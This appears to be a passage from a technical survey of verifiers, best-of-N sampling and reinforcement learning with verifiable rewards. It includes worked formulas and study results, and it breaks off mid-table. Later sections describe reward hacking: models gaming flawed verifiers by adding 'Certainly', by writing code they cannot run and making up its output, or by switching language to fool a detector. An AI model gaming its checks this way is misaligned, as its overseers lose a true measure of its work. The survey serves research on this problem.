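If the penalty for a faulty program equals the reward for a correct one, the system should stop after two attempts. If the penalty is 4 times the reward, only the first attempt is worthwhile, and above about 5 times, even the first attempt does more harm than good on average. In the real data, the share of faulty programs rose steeply with more attempts for Llama 3.1 70B but only gradually for the Code Llama and Command models, so more attempts were worthwhile for the latter two. The researchers could not explain the difference.

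*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports the same pattern in mathematics. Human experts rechecked answers that a verifier had accepted. The more attempts a model had needed to pass, the more often the accepted answer was wrong. Language-model judges underestimated the problem.

### Two quantities called the false positive rate

Stroebl and colleagues use "false positive rate" for the share of accepted answers that are wrong, while Iyengar uses it for the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts (f in the formula). These two rates can move in opposite directions as generators improve.

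Across 17 models on HumanEval, Iyengar found that f rose almost in step with the generator's ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Iyengar presents this as a replication of the 2024 result, but the 2024 study measured the other rate, which was lower for stronger models. The next table combines these two values of f with invented solve rates of 10% and 90%. Each generator writes 1,000 programs, and the tests accept every correct one.

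| | Weak generator | Strong generator |
|---|---|---|
| Correct programs | 100 | 900 |
| Wrong programs | 900 | 100 |
| Share of wrong programs that pass | 1.5% | 31% |
| Wrong programs that pass | 13.5 | 31 |
| Share of passing programs that are wrong | 11.9% | 3.3% |

A wrong program from the strong generator is about 20 times as likely to pass as one from the weak generator, but the strong generator writes so few wrong programs that its accepted programs are more likely to be correct. A plausible reason its wrong programs pass more often is that a strong model's mistakes affect only unusual inputs that basic tests leave out, while a weak model's mistakes often show up on any input.

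For verifiers that give scores, part of the problem is the threshold. On the 500 MATH problems, 16 of 19 trained scorers passed wrong answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model more often than wrong answers from an 8-billion-parameter one. Iyengar then set a separate threshold for each generator, so that 90% of its correct answers passed. With those thresholds, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often with only 9 of the 19 scorers, about what chance would give. Pass/fail tests have no threshold to adjust. With either kind of verifier, a developer who replaces the generator needs to measure the verifier's error rates again.

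### Why more judges can lower precision

Taking the majority of several judges does not remove the mistakes they share, and it can even make matters worse. Iyengar gives an exact condition for when this happens. Let F₁ and T₁ be the shares of wrong and correct answers that one judge call accepts, and Fₖ and Tₖ the shares that a majority of k calls accepts. The extra calls lower the precision ceiling exactly when

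Fₖ / F₁ > Tₖ / T₁

In one of the paper's examples, each judge has a 75% chance of accepting a plausible wrong answer and a 5% chance of accepting any other wrong answer. Plausible answers make up 60% of the wrong ones, so one judge accepts 47% of wrong answers on average, while the majority of a very large panel accepts the plausible 60%. If every judge accepts the same 90% of correct answers and rejects the rest, the panel also accepts 90%. When 40% of candidates are correct, using the panel instead of one judge therefore lowers the ceiling from 56% to 50%.

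Precision can rise even when false acceptances increase. Suppose each judge instead has a 60% chance of accepting any given correct answer. A very large panel then accepts all the correct answers, compared with 60% for a single judge. The panel still accepts more wrong answers, but the ceiling rises from 46% to 53%.

Both outcomes occur with real judges. Iyengar used published answers from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and verdicts from eight language models, sending each call to one of the eight at random. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

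| Effect of nine calls instead of one | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of wrong answers | × 1.05 | × 0.75 |
| Acceptance of correct answers | × 1.03 | × 1.07 |
| Average precision ceiling | unchanged at 72% | 57% to 64% |
| Change in success with 4 to 64 samples | −0.3 to +0.1 points | +1.2 to +4.8 points |

For a third of the wrong answers on MATH-500, at least six of the eight judges accepted the answer, so a majority vote could not remove it. Making nine calls lowered the ceiling on 61% of the problems but raised it enough on others that the average did not change.

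Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent opinions a panel contains. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority view of 100 human annotators counted as correct. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of φ, the effective number of votes is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The nine judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the panel was worth about 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, a panel of any size is worth at most 2.6 independent judges. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case.

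The panel was right on 72.0% of the items and its best member on 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Methods that give better judges more weight closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved. Some shared errors may come from ambiguous sentences, since Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, but that kind of difficulty explained only 7–14% of the gap on the main dataset.

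### Choosing the highest score

As N grows, best-of-N accuracy approaches the verifier's precision at the very top of its score range, which can be higher or lower than its average precision over all candidates above a threshold.

In this invented example, 30% of candidates are correct. Scores fall into three bands, and if several candidates tie for the highest band, the system picks one of them at random.

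| Score band | Verifier A: correct | Verifier A: wrong | Verifier B: correct | Verifier B: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1% | 2% | 3% | 0% |
| High | 26% | 5% | 24% | 7% |
| Low | 3% | 63% | 3% | 63% |

If the system accepts everything in the top two bands, both verifiers have t = 0.9 and f = 0.1, as in the earlier example. Their results are therefore identical when the system submits a random accepted candidate, but very different when it submits the highest-scoring one.

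| Samples | Random accepted candidate | Highest score, verifier A | Highest score, verifier B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 69% | 67% | 71% |
| 10 | 78% | 69% | 82% |
| 50 | 79% | 44% | 95% |
| 100 | 79% | 36% | 99% |

Verifier A overrates a few wrong answers, and a large pool of samples almost always contains one of them. This can explain declines such as the one Cobbe and colleagues saw beyond 400 samples. Error rates measured at a threshold would not show the difference between A and B.

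Iyengar found a similar contrast between benchmarks. Choosing answers by Weaver's combined score gave the right answer on 86–93% of the MATH-500 problems, compared with about 81% for accepting or rejecting answers with judges. On GPQA, the answer with the highest Weaver score was right only about 43% of the time, below the 46–49% for a single judge call.

### Over-optimising a learned score

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how a learned score goes wrong as selection becomes stronger. Human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" scorer in place of human raters. They trained smaller "proxy" scorers, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's preferences between pairs of responses. They then chose responses by proxy score and checked how the gold model rated them.

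They described the strength of selection by d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far selection shifts the distribution of responses away from the generator's usual output. For best-of-n, with natural logarithms,

d² = log n − (n − 1)/n

The average gold score, measured from the generator's starting level, followed

R = d(α − βd)

The gold score rises at first, peaks at d = α/(2β) and then falls. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, or about 147 samples. The gold score is 0.83 at 10 samples, 1.00 at the peak, 0.95 at 1,000 and 0.66 at 60,000. Because d grows slowly with the number of samples, the decline is gradual and easy to miss in a small experiment. The researchers chose this formula using runs of up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

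Larger proxies and more training data gave better gold scores, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger generator gained less from selection, but its gold score peaked at almost the same d.

As in Dalal and colleagues' model of beam search, ordinary random noise does not explain the decline. Gao and colleagues show that if true quality and noise are independent and normally distributed, a higher proxy score always predicts higher true quality, though the predicted increase in quality is smaller than the increase in score. The gold scorer is itself a model, so the experiment measures loss of agreement with that model rather than with people.

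Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how much selection a given amount of training data can support. With M comparisons and a divergence of K = d², the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

Selecting beyond K ≈ log M brings no further gain and risks exploiting the proxy's errors. Increasing the data from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the limit by only about 41%. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold scorer, this formula explained 97–99% of the variation.

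*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, the true reward in best-of-n either moves in one direction as n grows or changes direction once, so developers have at most one best value of n to find. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) trains a second model to predict the scorer's internal features on typical responses, then lowers the scores of candidates whose features this model predicts poorly, a sign that they are unusual. On GSM8K, accuracy with the original scores rose and then fell as the number of samples grew, while accuracy with the adjusted scores kept improving.

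### Using a cheap score to ration an expensive check

Some systems have both a cheap scorer and a reliable but expensive check, such as a full test suite. Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci (2026), in *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify*, ask how to find one verified answer at the lowest cost. If the system knew how scores relate to success, the best policy would be to check a candidate only when its chance of passing exceeds a threshold τ, which solves

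(cost of a check) × E[max(h − τ, 0)] = τ × (cost of a candidate)

Here h is a candidate's chance of passing, given its score, and E is the average over candidates. Suppose generating a candidate takes 1 unit of compute and checking it takes 10. One candidate in ten has h = 0.5, and the rest have h = 0.02. The threshold is then 0.25, so the system should check only the high scorers. Finding a candidate that passes then takes 40 units on average, compared with about 162 if the system checks every candidate.

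In practice the system doesn't know these chances, so the team's method, ADAP, works in rounds with growing budgets. In each round it adds new candidates to the pool and checks the highest-scoring unchecked ones. If a higher score never means a lower chance of passing, ADAP's expected use of resources is at most 154 times that of the best policy with full knowledge. This bound is large, but it holds for both easy and hard problems.

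The experiments assumed the same costs of 1 and 10. The cheapest fixed plan that also solved every problem cost 2.9 times as much as ADAP on competition mathematics and 5.5 times as much on programming. A fixed plan with the same average cost as ADAP succeeded in 74% of mathematics trials and 88% of programming trials. These figures cover only problems that the generator had answered correctly at least once, which excluded 33 of the 60 mathematics problems. On an unsolvable problem, ADAP would continue until something else stopped it.

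### Planning from a labelled pilot

Without an exact final check, a developer has to decide in advance how many samples to draw, from which models, and how much to verify. Iyengar proposes a planner called SPLIT, which works from a small pilot:

1. Draw typically 8 to 64 samples on each of a set of problems with known answers, and record which samples are correct and which the verifier accepts.
2. Estimate how difficulty varies between problems, the verifier's error rates, and how far different models and repeated judge calls make the same mistakes.
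3. Use the success formula to predict the result of every affordable plan, and choose the best.

On problems outside the pilot, some version of SPLIT came within 0.8 points of the best plan in hindsight in every setting, while each fixed rule in the comparison fell at least 2.5 points short in at least one setting. Part of that advantage comes from very small budgets. The rule "always use the strongest model" lost about 12 points on MATH, mostly because it submitted nothing when the budget was too small for a single sample. On programming problems with real tests, SPLIT's lead over the same rule was 0.3 points and not statistically significant.

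The best use of a verifier also changes with the number of samples. When an agent had one attempt at each software bug, rejecting patches that a language-model verifier scored below 0.5 reduced its success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because it had no other patch to submit. SPLIT used no verifier with one attempt, a lenient threshold with two, and a stricter threshold with four or more.

Models tend to fail on the same problems, which limits the gain from combining them. If Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B failed independently on MATH, mixing them would add 5 points. SPLIT predicted a gain of 2.4 points, and the actual gain was 1.6.

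A plan can be good even when its predicted success rate is wrong. If every prediction is 10 points too high, the ranking of the plans stays the same. On MATH, the largest prediction error averaged 11.1 points, but SPLIT's chosen plans fell only 0.54 points short of the best ones.

Forecasts of the success rate itself are less dependable. With a simulated verifier that accepted 10% of wrong answers, SPLIT's average error up to 8,192 samples was 1.9 points, compared with 7.6 for a power law. The power law kept predicting growth after success had levelled off. It did slightly better than SPLIT on coverage, and clearly better when the system submitted the highest-scoring patch. This selection depends on rare scores at the top of the range, which rarely appear in a small pilot.

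Averaging the judges' error rates over all questions also made the forecast inaccurate. On GPQA with 64 samples, the forecast gain from nine judge calls was 10.0 points, but the actual gain was 4.8. Judges' error rates vary with question difficulty, and a version of SPLIT that used separate error rates for each pilot question predicted a gain of 4.6 points.

Choosing the budget with the highest measured accuracy has a different weakness, because that budget may have scored highest by luck. Sarkar and Baichoo calculate that 6,400 answers are enough to estimate accuracy at every budget from 1 to 64 on a 100-question benchmark, but a standard method needs 192,000 for 95% confidence that all 64 estimates are within about 3 points. Their own method, which revisits every question so that differences between questions do not add noise, needed 79,133.

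A pilot also has to use the models the developer will deploy. In one test, Iyengar treated 175 software agents as successive attempts at the same bugs and forecast their combined coverage from a few of them. When a small pilot contained only the oldest agents, every forecasting method badly underestimated how many bugs the later agents would fix.

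## How do a verifier's verdicts become training?

The simplest way to train on a verifier's verdicts is to fine-tune the generator on the solutions that pass and discard the rest. Reinforcement learning also uses the failures.

### Fine-tuning on the solutions that pass

*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) turned this filtering into a loop. The team started with GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and gave it about ten worked examples and thousands of questions with known answers. In each round, the model wrote one solution per question, a program kept the solutions with the right final answer, and the team fine-tuned the original model on them. The fine-tuned model then wrote the solutions for the next round.

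A question that the model gets wrong adds nothing to the training set, so the loop stalls once the model stops solving new ones. The team therefore gave the model the right answer as a hint, asked for reasoning that led to it, and trained on that reasoning with the hint removed. With this addition, GPT-J reached 72.5% on CommonsenseQA, a set of five-option questions about everyday life, compared with 60.0% after training on the answers alone. A fine-tuned model 30 times larger reached 73.0%.

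A model that is given the answer as a hint can write a bad argument for it. *Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) reports that, in early experiments on mathematics, hints led to many more solutions with the right answer but wrong reasoning.

Another way to get more training data is to sample many solutions to each problem. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, sampled 100 per GSM8K problem and discarded those with wrong answers or wrong arithmetic. They kept one of the remaining solutions for each distinct list of equations. Adding these to the human-written solutions raised LLaMA-7B's accuracy from 35.9% to 41.7%.

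The same method, called rejection-sampling fine-tuning, did not improve LLaMA-33B, which scored 54.6% before and 54.5% after. On average, 89 of LLaMA-33B's 100 solutions were correct, but they contained only 2.8 distinct lists of equations, compared with 53 correct solutions and 5.3 distinct lists for LLaMA-7B. Pooling solutions from several models raised LLaMA-7B's score to 49.3%, so variety mattered more than the number of correct solutions.

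Singh and colleagues repeated the cycle of sampling and filtering with Google's PaLM 2 models. Their method, ReST-EM, draws 32 solutions to each MATH problem and keeps at most ten correct ones, so that easy problems do not dominate the training data. The largest model reached 41.9% after three rounds, compared with 40.3% after a single round with three times as many solutions. Accuracy on programming problems fell in the second round, probably because the model had overfitted the 2,342 training problems.

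Training on the model's own solutions also gave higher accuracy than training on human-written ones, when each set had one solution to each of the same roughly 5,000 problems. The researchers suspect this is because the model's solutions are closer to what it would write anyway.

### What filtering leaves out

ReST-EM adjusts the generator's parameters to increase the average of

r(x, y) · log p(y | x)

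Here p is the probability that the generator writes solution y to problem x, and r is 1 if the solution passes and 0 if it fails. A failed solution contributes nothing, however often the generator repeats the mistake. The mistake becomes less likely only because passing solutions take up more of the probability.

Hard problems can drop out of the training data because the generator never samples a correct solution. If it solves a problem 2% of the time, there is a 52% chance that none of 32 solutions is correct. A problem that it solves 90% of the time yields about 29 correct solutions, of which ReST-EM keeps ten.

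If a generator were fine-tuned on an unlimited number of its own passing solutions and learned their distribution exactly, it would write each one with its old probability divided by its old success rate. A passing solution that was twice as likely as another would remain twice as likely, and one that the generator could never write would still have probability zero. Real fine-tuning is less exact, and what a model learns on one problem affects its answers to others, so after a later round it can solve problems that it could not solve before.

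### Comparing answers within a group

RLVR can learn from failures by comparing them with successes on the same problem. In group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024, the generator writes a group of G answers and the verifier gives each one a reward r. The advantage of answer i is

A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation

with the mean and standard deviation taken over the group. Suppose 2 of 8 answers are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each correct answer then has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. These figures use the standard deviation that divides by G, as do Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, who also use GRPO to train a model to judge its own answers.

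| Correct answers out of 8 | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

The update makes the tokens in an answer more likely if the answer's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Rare successes and rare failures both produce large updates, in opposite directions. Every token in an answer has the same advantage, so a sound first step in a failed solution becomes less likely along with the mistake that followed it.

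GRPO also limits how far one batch of answers can move the generator. If ρ is a token's new probability divided by its old one, the token contributes

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

where "clip" keeps ρ within the stated range. With ε = 0.2, making a token in a correct answer more than 1.2 times as likely brings no further gain. An older method, PPO, applies the same limit but uses a second network, usually about as large as the generator, to estimate the reward to expect. GRPO saves that cost by using the group's mean.

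When all the answers in a group fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The same happens when all of them pass. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that the problems a model most needs to learn are the ones most likely to produce such groups. If the generator solves a problem with probability q, the chance of a group with both successes and failures is

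1 − q^G − (1 − q)^G

GRPO learns from a failed answer only if another answer in the group succeeds. If each answer succeeds with probability q, a group of 8 has a 90% chance of containing at least one success when q is 0.25, but only an 8% chance when q is 0.01.

### DeepSeek-R1 and its simple rewards

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) showed how much a large model could learn from such a simple reward. The DeepSeek team trained R1-Zero from a 671-billion-parameter base model without first fine-tuning it on worked solutions. One reward came from a program that checked mathematics answers against a key and ran code against tests. A second reward, with equal weight, went to answers that placed the reasoning between the required tags. Neither reward depended on the content of the reasoning.

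At each training step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions. Over 10,400 steps, its accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its solutions also became much longer, and it began to check its work and try alternative approaches.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For the released model, R1, the team added fine-tuning on more readable examples and further reinforcement learning. They used trained scorers for general requests, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training on those scores could lead to reward hacking. R1 reached 79.8% on the AIME.

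Guo and colleagues had also tried step verifiers, and gave three reasons for abandoning them in training:

- It is hard to define a step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to judge whether a step is correct. Automatic labels may be poor, and human labelling does not scale.
- The generator learns to exploit a trained verifier, and retraining the verifier costs computation and complicates the process.

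They still considered step verifiers useful for ranking finished answers and guiding search, but not worth the extra computation in large-scale reinforcement learning.

Their attempt at tree search used a trained model to estimate the value of partial solutions, then trained both that model and the generator on the results. Because text allows far more continuations than chess allows moves, the team capped the number of branches, but the search could then get stuck on mediocre solutions. The value model guided every step, but it was hard to train well enough for the generator to keep improving. The researchers said their failures do not prove these methods unworkable.

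### Evidence for and against DeepSeek's choice

By contrast, Setlur and colleagues reported a gain in 2024 from step rewards based on progress. Their models were much smaller than R1, so it is unclear whether the gain would hold at R1's training scale.

Tree search has also worked in training, at least for a small model. *DeepSearch* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) applied it to a 1.5-billion-parameter model without the kind of value model that had caused trouble at DeepSeek. The system checks each finished solution against the answer key and passes a score of +1 or −1 back along its steps, giving later steps more weight. In a ten-step solution, the last step gets the full score, the fifth gets half and the first gets a tenth. If the search finds no correct solution, the system trains on the wrong solution the generator was most confident in, as an example of what to avoid.

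Because search takes a lot of compute, the team used it only on problems that the model solved less than a quarter of the time, and stored correct solutions for reuse. The resulting model averaged 62.95% on a set of mathematics benchmarks, and its training took 5.7 times fewer GPU hours than extended training without search. This weakens DeepSeek's case against search, but R1's base model is over 400 times larger, and searching on every hard problem would take far more compute with a model of that size.

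### New ability, or better use of an old one?

A model that scores higher after RLVR may have learned to solve new problems or only become more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to distinguish these possibilities by comparing coverage before and after training.

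The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts in mathematics, programming and problems with images. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts. In one training run, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

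Training can make a model better at one problem and worse at another. Suppose a base model solves problem A 10% of the time and problem B 2% of the time. After training, it might solve A 80% of the time and never solve B.

| | Base model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average success with one attempt | 6% | 40% |
| Average coverage with 256 attempts | 99.7% | 50% |

When answers are sampled in groups of eight, 85% of the groups for B contain no correct answer, so B seldom contributes to the update. Training on other problems changes the same parameters and can remove the unusual approach that B requires.

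Yue and colleagues checked several other explanations. Lucky guesses were not the main explanation. For the hardest GSM8K problems each model solved, they found at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 from the base model and 23 of 25 from the trained one. Raising the trained model's temperature to make its answers as varied as the base model's recovered only part of the lost coverage. The base model also assigned high probability to solutions written by the trained model, but that test covered only two problems, so it is weak support for their broader statement that the base model already contains all the trained model's reasoning paths.

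Researchers often call this effect sharpening. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) uses the word for any process that shifts a model towards responses it already rates highly, for instance by their probability. A model can rate a response highly and still have trouble finding it. Suppose it starts with word A 60% of the time, followed by one of three equally likely endings, and with word B 40% of the time, always followed by the same ending. Picking the likeliest word at each point gives a response that starts with A and has probability 20%, but the likeliest whole response starts with B and has probability 40%. Searching for the likeliest whole response can take enormous computation when solutions are long, so training a model to write the better response straight away is useful even if the training adds no new knowledge.

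RLVR isn't sharpening in this strict sense, because its reward comes from an outside check and can favour a correct answer that the model was unlikely to give. In the dispute over RLVR, "sharpening" usually means, more loosely, that training concentrates probability on correct solutions the base model could already write.

### Replies to the sharpening account

Training on correct solutions does not always reduce coverage. After ReST-EM, the largest PaLM 2 model had higher coverage at every number of samples that Singh and colleagues plotted, although the gain was usually largest with one sample. Unlike a long reinforcement learning run, ReST-EM restarts from the base model each round, which may help preserve variety.

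The most direct reply is *ProRL* (2025), in which Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for longer, more than 2,000 steps, on a wider mix of tasks. They also took measures to stop its answers becoming too uniform. They reported higher coverage than the starting model's, including on some tasks where the starting model failed no matter how many attempts it had. However, Wu and colleagues cite the same line of work as evidence that the gains level off after thousands of steps.

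Cai and colleagues addressed the groups that contain no success in a different way. They drew 256 answers to each training problem to find the problems at the edge of the model's ability. In each round, they fine-tuned the model on a stronger model's solutions to just 20 of these problems, and then ran GRPO. After three rounds, coverage with 256 attempts was on average 9.8 points higher than the base models', across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points.

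That result shows that reinforcement learning can build on a few outside solutions, but not that verdicts alone add ability, because part of the new reasoning came from the teacher. Yue and colleagues had found that training on a stronger model's solutions, known as distillation, raised coverage at every number of attempts.

The disagreement also depends on where one draws the line between "rare" and "impossible". If a base model solves a problem once in 100,000 attempts, its coverage with 256 attempts is 0.26%, and a benchmark will almost certainly count the problem as unsolved. If training on easier problems then raises the success rate to 10%, the model appears to have gained a new ability, although the base model could already have written the solution. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random tokens would produce a correct solution with enough attempts. Coverage can therefore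 show what a model can do within a given number of attempts, but not whether an ability is entirely new.

### Learning from verdicts or imitating solutions

For smaller models, imitation has sometimes worked much better than reinforcement learning. Guo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B with reinforcement learning for over 10,000 steps, and it scored 47.0% on the 2024 AIME. The same base model scored 72.6% after fine-tuning on 800,000 samples generated with R1.

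Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025) nevertheless argue, in *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal*, that training with verification should scale better. They compare two uses of the same data budget. One copies successful solutions, and the other uses correctness rewards or a trained verifier to improve the model's own solutions. They prove that the advantage of verification grows as models write longer solutions, under two main assumptions:

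- **Varied solutions.** The base model solves the same problem in many ways, with different lengths and styles. An imitator has to learn all this variation, including the parts that do not affect correctness, whereas a verifier only has to tell better solutions from worse ones.
- **Uneven rewards.** The base model has a reasonable chance of writing a solution that scores well above its own average. If 10% of its solutions score 0.8 and the average is 0.3, training can shift towards the better ones. If every solution scores 0.3, there is nothing to select, as in a GRPO group with equal rewards.

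Their experiments with models of 3, 8 and 32 billion parameters support the theory. The theory is compatible with DeepSeek's result because R1 was a far stronger teacher and could supply solutions that the smaller model would rarely find. R1 had also acquired its skill through reinforcement learning. The theory is more relevant when no such teacher exists, as when a developer is training the strongest model available.

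### Rewards without a reference answer

Answers to some tasks, such as Sudoku, are easy to check even without an answer key. In *RESYN*, He, Weir and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 418 small programs, each of which generates puzzles of one type and checks the answers. In a typical puzzle, the goal is to find the path through a grid of numbers with the smallest total, and the program computes the true minimum with a standard algorithm. The team discarded puzzle types that did not become harder for the model as the difficulty setting rose, which removed many trivial or impossible ones.

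Training on 16,000 of these puzzles raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 65.9% to 75.2% on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, and from 9.8% to 14.0% on the 2024 AIME, although the training set contained no dedicated mathematics data. Rewards checked by a program gave a relative gain of 14% on BIG-Bench Hard, compared with 4% when the rewards relied on answers that a language model had worked out without code.

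A program cannot judge a piece of medical advice or an essay in this way. Rubric rewards break the judgement into smaller questions. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal, Wang and colleagues give each prompt its own list of weighted criteria, and a language model judges whether a response meets each one. The reward is the combined weight of the criteria met, divided by the total weight. Suppose a rubric gives 5 points for advising urgent care, 3 for asking about current medicines and 2 for using plain language. A response that meets the first and last criteria gets 7 of the 10 points, so its reward is 0.7.

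GRPO then uses these rewards like any others. If four responses score 0.3, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.7, their advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. With partial credit, a group with no perfect response can still provide a training signal. In medicine and science, Gunjal and colleagues found that rubrics worked better than asking a judge for a single overall rating.

Dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the differences between scores. Scores of 0.49, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51 give the same advantages as the group above, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that some versions add to the denominator. If a judge's scores vary slightly at random, GRPO can turn that noise into a full-sized update.

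## What does training do when the verifier is wrong?

A verifier that accepts wrong answers during reinforcement learning can teach the model to produce more of them. The harm depends mainly on whether the verifier's mistakes follow a pattern that the model can learn.

Measured reward is the average score from the verifier, and true reward is the average score that a perfect verifier would give. Normally both rise during training. In reward hacking, measured reward rises while true reward stagnates or falls. Gao and colleagues found a similar pattern when they selected answers by a learned score. Developers usually see only the measured reward.

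### Random and systematic errors

A verifier's error is random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is correct, as when the verifier reverses one verdict in ten by chance. It is systematic if the probability depends on something else, such as the answer's format or a keyword. A model cannot learn to cause random errors, but it can learn to cause or avoid systematic ones.

Suppose a verifier randomly accepts a share t of correct answers and a share f of wrong ones. On average, a correct answer then earns more than a wrong one by

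J = t − f

With t = 0.9 and f = 0.1, J is 0.8, so the gap in average reward between right and wrong answers shrinks by a fifth but still favours right answers. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) argues that random errors mostly slow learning as long as J is positive. If J is zero, the verdicts carry no information, and if it is negative, they favour wrong answers.

Systematic verifier errors can do much worse. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a program can check exactly. They then added one flaw at a time to the verifier.

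| Flaw in the verifier | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Makes a moderate number of random errors | Rises more slowly, ends about as high |
| Rejects correct answers in one common format | Rises more slowly, ends about as high |
| Accepts answers close to the right one | Stops rising early |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | Stops rising early |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | Collapses to near zero |

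With "Certainly", the model added the word to the start of its answers and mostly kept reasoning correctly. Nearly every answer then passed, so rewards within GRPO groups were mostly equal and the model had little to learn from. With "python", the model wrote code that it could not run and made up the output. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 85.6% for an exact verifier.

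Egashira and colleagues explain the difference using what they call conditional advantage, the average advantage that answers containing the keyword would have under an exact verifier. In the earlier GRPO example, with two correct answers out of eight, a correct answer had an advantage of +1.73 and a wrong one −0.58. The keyword's conditional advantage is therefore +0.58 if it appears in one correct and one wrong answer, and −0.58 if it appears only in wrong answers. When a pattern was common from the start, training plateaued if the pattern's conditional advantage was positive and collapsed if it was negative. Rare patterns with a negative conditional advantage usually disappeared before they had much effect.

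The verifier's overall error rate did not predict these outcomes. When the team halved the range of accepted near misses by allowing only those on one side of the right answer, the verifier made fewer mistakes but training went worse. The one-sided rule probably taught the model to err consistently in that direction.

Models often learned to avoid wrong rejections. When the verifier rejected every answer in English, the Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, and the OLMo model learned to insert repetitive words that made the language detector misclassify its answers. Both then improved at arithmetic.

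Using an exact verifier on some training steps also helped. Using it on one step in ten was enough to delay training that would otherwise have plateaued, rather than stall it, but preventing collapse required it on half the steps.

### A task where the true reward is known

Outside exercises like these, researchers rarely know the true reward of each answer. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a more realistic task in which a program can compute the true reward. In this task, access rules allow or block a software agent's action depending on ten features, such as the tool, the target domain and the user's role. The model must state the decision and cite the features that determined it.

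The features have 124,416 possible combinations of values, few enough for a program to examine them all. For each decision, the program lists every minimal sufficient reason, meaning a smallest set of features that settles the decision whatever values the others take. The true score, called faithfulness, is

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

minus penalties for excessive length or a wrong decision. P is the share of cited features that belong to a minimal reason, and R is the largest share of any one minimal reason that the explanation covers. If three features settle a decision, citing exactly those three scores 1. Citing them along with five irrelevant ones lowers P to 3/8 and the score to 0.55.

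The team built seven kinds of flawed verifier and audited all except the language-model judge before training any model against them. They generated explanations of known quality and measured each verifier's selection error, which is how often it preferred the worse of two explanations, counting a tie as half. Choosing at random would give a selection error of 0.5. They also recorded whether a verifier's scores were too high on average (optimistic) or too low (pessimistic).

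Next, they trained a 4-billion-parameter model against each verifier for 150 steps. The exact program also scored every answer, but its scores did not affect the training. The model started with a faithfulness of 0.731 on access rules it had not trained on. Two final scores in the table come from runs with different random seeds.

| Verifier | Selection error | Final faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
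| Sufficiency: do the cited features settle the decision? | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall: does the explanation include the features that matter? | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Outcome: is the decision right? | 0.504 | 0.714 |
| Misreads each feature 5% of the time | 0.043 | 0.821 |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Misreads each feature 30% of the time | 0.308 | 0.641 |
| Confuses related features | 0.030 | 0.844, 0.806 |
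| Lacks one of the access rules | 0.02–0.04 | 0.875, 0.840 |
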